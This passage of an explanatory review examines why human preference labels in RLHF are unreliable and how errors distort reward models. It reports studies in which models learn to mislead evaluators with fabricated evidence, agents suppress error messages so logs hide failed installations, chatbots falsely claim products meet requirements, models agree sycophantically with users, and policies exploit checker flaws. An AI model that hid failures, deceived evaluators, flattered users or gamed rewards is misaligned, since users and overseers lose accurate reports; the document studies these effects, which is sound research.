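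Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether inconsistency was concentrated in particular groups. Age, politics, ethnicity and the other traits they tested explained almost none of it, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude one demographic group. It would still exclude permissive people more often than strict ones, and the data can't show how many of them were careless and how many held a real minority view. A filter based on repeated items would be fairer, because people with unusual but consistent views would pass. Algorithms that give unreliable annotators less weight have the same problem if they treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. The paper leaves open whether any such filtering improves the reward model.

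### Deadlines, unclear instructions and stress

Some unreliable labels have simpler causes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) with the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the conditions of data workers in the United States. It draws on a survey of 160 people and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, and a union has an interest in documenting such complaints. The sample includes search raters and content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers. The report's percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for all annotators.

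About 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and the worker received nothing, so somebody who reads carefully can earn less than somebody who skims.

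Many respondents also didn't know what their employers wanted. Only 14% said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. One fact-checker complained of instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession. If a rule changes halfway through a project, two careful people can give opposite labels because they followed different versions, and a researcher who sees only the labels might conclude that one of them was unreliable.

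AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google changed its instructions to raters in late 2024. Google had previously encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but then told them to rate the parts they understood. This is roughly the opposite of adding an "I don't know" option to a survey, and it would probably produce more non-attitudes.

An annotator's judgement may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fifth of all labels came from stressed annotators, and they chose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, an even split would become 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting answer.

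Such a shift could escape the usual checks. Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material might all shift in the same direction and still agree with each other. A reward model tested on other labels from the same team would also look accurate. Shared conditions would make the sample less informative too. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

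But these numbers are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no ratings, and most of the evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would look for the comforting style in three versions of a public model, but they acknowledge that finding it would not show that stressed annotators caused it. A direct test would follow individual annotators as their exposure to distressing material builds up, and would need records that companies and their vendors keep private.

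### Contractors who use AI or choose the worst answer

Other labels don't reflect the annotator's judgement at all. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some of these projects can have more than ten thousand workers, according to an internal document. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

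A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

A few anonymous accounts can show that these things happen, and Mercor's statement supports the claim that vendors dismiss people for using AI, but this evidence doesn't establish how often any of it happens. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 10%. People who contact a reporter aren't a random sample, and nobody independently checked the saboteur's labels.

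Some kinds of misconduct are also easier to catch than others. On pairs with a clear winner, people who click at random or always pick the worse answer stand out if several others label the same pairs. Contractors who copy a chatbot's choices may agree with their colleagues as often as honest workers do, or more often if their colleagues use the same chatbot. According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they may not use detection software because it is unreliable. Wording and punctuation can reveal that a chatbot wrote a critique, but they can't help when a contractor only chooses between two answers.

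### Disagreement with good reasons

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

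Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, often assigning more than one to a pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when somebody asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements, and an unclear request to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, and that it is therefore wrong to treat dissent as noise.

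Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, and agreed only moderately on what the causes were (kappa was just under 0.6). Most pairs of answers differ in length, so length could explain almost any disagreement. One annotator may have preferred the short necklace answer because they like brevity, and another may have given the same label because they had a deadline and didn't finish reading the long one.

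Asking the annotators again would help to separate these explanations, since a real preference for brevity should last from one week to the next. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Without repeated judgments, the strength of the stated preferences is a rough guide. If slight preferences are as unstable as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests, the best candidates for real disagreement are pairs in which some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, compared with 39% and 24% for all disagreements. Even the smaller shares are too large to attribute to a few careless annotators.

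Annotators can also disagree for reasons other than taste or error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the material, the design of the task and the annotators themselves, and notes that these causes interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read the same ambiguous sentence differently. One prompt in HelpSteer2 was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). In one answer, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it played along and displayed a command prompt. Two annotators with the same tastes who are equally careful may choose differently here because they guess differently about what the user wanted.

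## What can annotators not see, and what do they reward instead?

When two annotators guess differently about a request, both lack something the user knows, and often they lack much more. Suppose someone writes to a coding assistant that can run commands on their computer: "My nightly backup keeps failing. I think it's a permissions problem. Can you fix it?" An annotator must choose between two answers. In answer A, which is four paragraphs long, the assistant agrees that permissions were the problem, lists the commands it ran and says the backup now works. In answer B, which is two sentences long, the assistant says the disk is probably full and the backup is still failing.

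The contractor doesn't know what the backup is for or what the user has already tried. Making room on a full disk may mean deleting old copies, which could be harmless if they are holiday photos but illegal if they are an accountant's records. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to consider how happy they would be with each answer. With such an instruction, the contractor knows whose interests matter but still has to guess what the files are and who they belong to.

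The contractor may also lack the knowledge to check the answer. Someone who has never dealt with file permissions can't tell whether the commands in answer A would fix anything. Even an expert couldn't inspect the computer and would have to rely on the assistant's report of what it did there. That report might look the same if one of the commands only silenced the error message. And nobody will learn whether the backup works until the user needs it, perhaps a year after the contractor chose an answer.

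The contractor can see that answer A is long, sounds confident and agrees with the user. Each of these qualities can win an annotator's approval, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Confidence and length

Hosking and colleagues measured how well a confident tone hides mistakes. In 2023 they had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers in which each group found factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

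| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the most errors in the unsure answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The unsure answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' own figures are rough. Their 300 answers covered five writing styles, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. They also acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' overall shortfall is far too large for these problems to explain. Complex language did not have the same effect as confidence. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

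Annotators may also give factual errors little weight. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. So an answer could score well with one group even if the other had found a mistake in it.

First impressions seem to affect the search for errors too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer the model had written to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. People may also overlook errors in answers that make a good first impression.

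The evidence on length is weaker. Quality scores in the same study rose with length until the answers became repetitive, but longer answers may also have been more useful. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues that is closer to the backup example. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human answers on programming questions 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference partly to the answers' wordy, chatty style. Neither study varied length while keeping content the same, so neither shows how much length alone matters.

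### Agreement with the asker

In answer A, the assistant also accepted the user's theory about permissions. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for a preference for such agreement in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choice when the others were equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

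In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how often annotators reward agreement with a user who is wrong. They used three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer went along with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

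People had a weak overall preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, they chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable, since people also preferred agreement when the user had made a valid factual claim.

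The datasets differed most when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, so they had context that crowdworkers lack, and they still rewarded agreement when they were wrong. This suggests that some of the preference comes from wanting to be told they are right, which more context wouldn't change. The datasets also contain different prompts and models, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

 

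Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter. Unlike the 2023 regression, their comparison doesn't hold other features equal, so the two results don't contradict each other. The language model that did the grading is another source of error, though it matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 test items.

Models still agree with users far too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to endorse incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Annotators may not be the only cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge and found that it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often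 when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played them down. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, without any new training.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

A conscientious contractor might try to check answer A instead of trusting its tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well such checks work before and after a model goes through RLHF. They used two tasks with known correct answers and two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards.

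In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

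After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the reading task, when the reward came from people's judgements of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. When the reward came from Chatbot Arena votes, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

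The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which was easy to catch. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One wrong answer came with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

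After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, usually three to five simple ones. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program failed the first one. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and still made more mistakes.

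The Chatbot Arena result, whose reward came from real preference votes, is better evidence about ordinary RLHF than the programming result. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule imitated human judgement fairly well, but using it was close to instructing the model to pass simple tests.

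When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. That makes the imperfect reward a more likely cause than the training procedure. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the acceptance rates measure only how often evaluators accept wrong answers, and this experiment can't show how convincing a stronger model's wrong answers would be.

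### When the annotator sees only the log

The programming students could read the whole program, but an annotator judging an agent that works on somebody's computer may see only a log of its actions. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install a graphics card driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. The agent can add a few characters to its command that suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. What actually happened has a true value, G, which the annotator can't see. The annotator instead thinks of the events that could have produced the log, gives each a probability, and judges the log by the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities. This average is called G_obs.

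The annotator's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of G. A reward model fitted to those choices learns G_obs, and more labels only make its estimate of G_obs more accurate.

Suppose installing the driver alone is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the annotator dislikes concealment. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the annotator thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or to have stopped after installing the driver.

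An agent that logs its errors has a true average value of

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5

The log reveals what happened either way, so the agent also appears to be worth 3.5. An agent that hides its errors has a true value of

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0

But when it fails, the annotator sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA and values it at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. The apparent value of the agent is therefore

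0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

RLHF favours the agent that hides its errors, although the annotator would prefer the other agent if they could see everything. This changes only if the annotator thinks the probability that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure is above five in six.

The general result rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects an agent that looks better than the best possible agent but is actually worse, annotators must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best agent. They call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, which refers to the annotators' false beliefs and doesn't require any intention to deceive. They call it overjustification when an agent reduces underestimation at the expense of true value, for example by spending effort on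 proving that it has done its work. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and it also applies to DPO.

### How trust changes the label

The annotator's beliefs about the agent matter as much as the log. In a second example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can either stop there or try to install NumPy, a numerical library. The installation again works half the time. Compared with stopping, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. The usual log records errors but not successes. The agent can instead produce a detailed log that proves the installation succeeded, but this lowers the value of success to 4 because the annotator doesn't want to read it.

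The table compares an annotator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success with one who thinks the chance is 90%:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the usual log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the detailed log when the annotator is distrustful, an example of overjustification, and selects an agent that does nothing and gets credit for a success when the annotator is trusting. It doesn't select the best option at any level of trust. The annotator gives a silent log the same credit whether the agent succeeded or never tried, and only an agent that tries can produce a visible error.

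Lang and colleagues confirmed most of these predictions in small simulations, using artificial annotators with beliefs they had specified. The results show how beliefs about an agent could change the labels for identical logs, but they don't measure what real annotators believe. Those beliefs could also become outdated. A contractor who has seen many honest reports may trust answer A, even if later training has changed how the assistant reports its failures.

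A developer who knew the annotators' beliefs could take them into account when fitting the reward. This produced the best agent in three of four test cases but failed in the other, a version of the CUDA example. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the developer can't tell from the labels how the annotator values each possibility separately. In practice, developers also don't know annotators' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

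### Feedback after the outcome

Even a complete log wouldn't show the contractor what happens when the user tries to restore their files. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback that evaluators gave right after a conversation with feedback they gave after learning its consequences.

The main setting was a simulated shop. A chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer, who had a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution, had to ask the chatbot about them. The customer then bought something or left. One chatbot was trained on ratings based only on the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator learned how the purchase had turned out. A language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training, so the ratings did not come from humans.

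When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases got worse. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome told the customer that none of the products met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots with 200 people. Before learning how their purchases had turned out, participants rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. An annotator who compared the chatbots right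 after the conversation would have had almost no reason to prefer the honest one.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Raising a customer's hopes can improve an immediate rating, but it can't change a television's features. Liang and colleagues argue that this advantage remains even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot's answer can't distort it. However, the shop had a table of correct product features, whereas to simulate the consequences of answer A, a model would have to work out whether the commands repaired the backup, which the contractor couldn't do. If the model consistently overrated some kind of repair, training could still favour that repair.

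### Do experts, tools and more time help?

More careful checking catches more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to use Google or Wikipedia, but paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that covers less than three minutes. The researchers checked more carefully and, among answers from models given no instruction about tone, found nearly five times as many with factual errors as the crowdworkers did. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of time, expertise and motivation, but giving contractors a search engine may help little if they have no time to use it.

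Time also helped with the reading task, where the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But in the same experiment, one of the two reading reward models was trained on judgements also made without a time limit, and the model tuned on it still became much better at misleading evaluators who had three minutes. The reward model may have copied those judgements badly, or the judgements themselves may have been flawed.

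Tools help only as far as the annotator knows what to look for. The students could run any test, but they mostly wrote simple ones, which the tuned model's programs passed. The official tests, about 34 per problem, worked much better as a reward. But a developer who has such tests can use them directly and doesn't need an annotator's opinion. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their study can't show how much better a professional programmer would have done than the students.

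Expertise doesn't help much when annotators lack information about the user. A systems administrator might see that the commands in answer A are useless, but wouldn't know whether the user is allowed to delete old records. A summary of the user's earlier conversations, like those that some Project Lily contractors see, could help. To judge hidden actions, annotators need the full record of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full records with many cheap ones based on partial records. They also suggest letting annotators question the model about what it did, but no one yet knows how to make its answers reliably truthful.

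No one, including the user, can see consequences that haven't happened yet. Chatbot Arena's voters knew why they had asked their questions, but they voted before they could find out how well the answers worked. Training on their votes produced the reading model whose wrong answers people accepted 70.2% of the time.

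## How do labelling errors change the reward and the trained model?

A misclick, an unusual taste and a vote cast before the outcome was known all enter the training data as a label that marks one answer as better, but they affect the reward very differently. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into what people really want, shallow features that happen to go with it, and random variation. Random variation means a developer needs more data, while learning the shallow features leads to reward hacking.

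The small examples below illustrate these effects using the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a preference rate P into a score gap of ln(P / (1 − P)).

### Random flips

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but click the wrong button with probability e. A gets the label if they prefer A and click correctly, or prefer B and misclick:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

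With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.74. The fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50% given enough labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Choosing at random on 40% of pairs has the same effect as misclicking on 20%.

Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

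| True preference for A | True gap | Preference with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Tuning also moves the policy less when the gap is smaller. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty β is 0.5, the tuned model favours A by 81 to one with a gap of 2.20, but by only about eight to one with a gap of 1.05. A developer can partly make up for this by lowering β.

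Labelling errors also increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be equally sure which answer in a nearly evenly split pair is preferred more often. For 20% flips, that is about 2.8 times as many. Even without errors, a single pair needs many labels. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating one pair's preference rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 81 to 97 labels when the rate is between 30% and 70%. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so errors have to cancel out across similar pairs.

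### A bonus for confidence

Errors that favour a feature don't cancel out. Suppose a careful answer deserves to score 0.5 more than a confident one, but the annotators' liking for confidence adds 0.8 to the confident answer's score. The fitted gap is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the worse answer gets 57% of the labels. Without that liking for confidence, the careful answer would have got 62%.

More labels make this worse. A majority vote picks the worse answer about 69% of the time with 11 annotators, about 93% with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

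The bonus reverses only some comparisons, because a careful answer that is better by more than 0.8 still wins. The bonus matters most when the difference in quality is small or when annotators can't see it.

### The wrong mix of people

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but some people always prefer answer X and the rest always prefer answer Y. Among the annotators, 80% prefer X, but only 40% of the users do. The annotators' labels give X a lead of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 over Y, whereas the users' choices would have put X behind, at ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41.

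If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, the tuned model gives X 94% of the time, and 41% of users get the answer they prefer. If users had supplied the labels, the model would give Y 69% of the time, and 54% of users would get the answer they prefer. Checking whether each annotator is consistent wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would make the same choice every time.

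### People with more at stake

A representative sample of careful annotators can still produce a misleading reward, because labels record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, 60% of people gain 1 from an answer and 40% lose 5. If everybody chooses without error, the answer gets 60% of the labels and a reward 0.41 higher than the alternative's, but its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

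*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on their feedback, and it mentions the grant less often. Most students then have slightly less to read, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

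Some inconsistency in people's choices would help here. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry formula according to their own stakes. Those who would gain 1 from the harmful answer choose it 73% of the time, and those who would lose 5 choose it 0.7% of the time. Overall it gets about 44% of the labels and loses, as it should, because the people with little at stake choose less consistently. Misclicks don't have this benefit because people are just as likely to misclick when a lot is at stake. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, the harmful answer would still get 56%.

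### Scores as a count of votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed or how tired they were. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a term from voting theory for an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited labels and compares all pairs equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. It doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

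This ranking can conflict with the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B gets the higher score although most annotators prefer A. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher. Ranking B first may be acceptable here, since nobody ranks it last, but the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data.

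Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that some noise is harmless. If hidden context changes the value of each answer by a random amount, and these amounts are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the scores rank answers by their average value to people. Without that condition the ranking can be wrong, and no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank the answers correctly, even with unlimited data. For example, if the 60% in the example with unequal stakes gained 5 and the 40% lost 1, the average effect would be +2.6 instead of −1.4, but error-free labels would be the same.

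Hidden context affected reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators judged one part of the dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both parts gets no information about which standard applied to each label. Researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The model trained on both could make these errors even if every annotator followed their instructions perfectly.

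### How much can the average user lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could have given users to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average benefit that was possible.

In the paper's model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users may disagree completely. Each user compares answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own values multiplied by a number s. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) A higher s means more consistent choices. At s = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 99.3% of the time. The annotators are a random sample of the users, and the number of labels is unlimited.

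If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This is about 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10. The proof constructs a population whose labels contain no useful information. For example, let s = 5 and suppose that about 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the many others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The small group almost always picks the special answer, while the large group picks against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, users overall split 50/50 on every pair of answers. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but no algorithm can tell from the labels which one is special.

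Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time, instead of giving each answer a score. RLHF and DPO have higher distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that when nothing limits how far the policy may move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above (6.4 at s = 5) and, for large s, at least about s. With a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s.

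The exponential case depends on a third answer, as in the Borda example. Most comparisons are between A or B and a popular answer C, which the starting model almost never gives. The scores of A and B therefore depend mainly on how often each beats C. A tiny minority who love B can give it a higher score than A, although A is worth far more to the average user. The limit prevents the policy from switching to C, so it learns to give B.

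These results concern populations constructed to make losses large, so they don't show how much real users lose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, studied a more ordinary case, using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They calculated the distortion separately for each group of coffee drinkers. In the worst-off group it averaged 1.28 with Nash learning, so that group got about 78% of the enjoyment that the best fixed mix of coffees would have given it. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an essay, but the example suggests that losses can be far smaller than the worst case.

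### Why tuning enlarges systematic errors

Labelling errors first affect the reward model's scores. Tuning then favours answers with high scores, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose a reward model scores most answers accurately but greatly overrates one in 50, perhaps because of an odd phrase. This flaw hardly affects its results on a test set. But if a program generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%, so the program will usually keep an overrated answer.

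Reinforcement learning can strengthen the annotators' preference for confident answers because it changes which answers the model produces. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.3 in favour of the confident answer becomes odds of about 20 to one. The tuned model therefore gives that answer 95% of the time, although the annotators picked it 57% of the time. The policy can also become more confident than any answer the annotators saw, and we can't tell from their labels whether they would still approve.

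Random errors in the scores also make the selected answer look better than it is, but they do less harm. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, about half of the selected answer's apparent advantage is real, so selection still improves quality.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this difference in a related setting, where a program or another language model checks each answer to set the reward. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger of this kind made the checker accept wrong answers only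 half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

There are exceptions, such as one model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Chance also affects whether a policy discovers a flaw. In a study that used a language model as the judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which the judge accepted. None of these experiments involved human annotators. A reward model fitted to many people's labels averages out some of the errors that a checker would pass straight to the policy, but it can still have flaws that the policy can exploit.

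Over-optimisation is when the reward model's score keeps rising after the true quality has stopped improving. The best-known study of it is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), which showed, according to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), that the score eventually diverges from the true reward.

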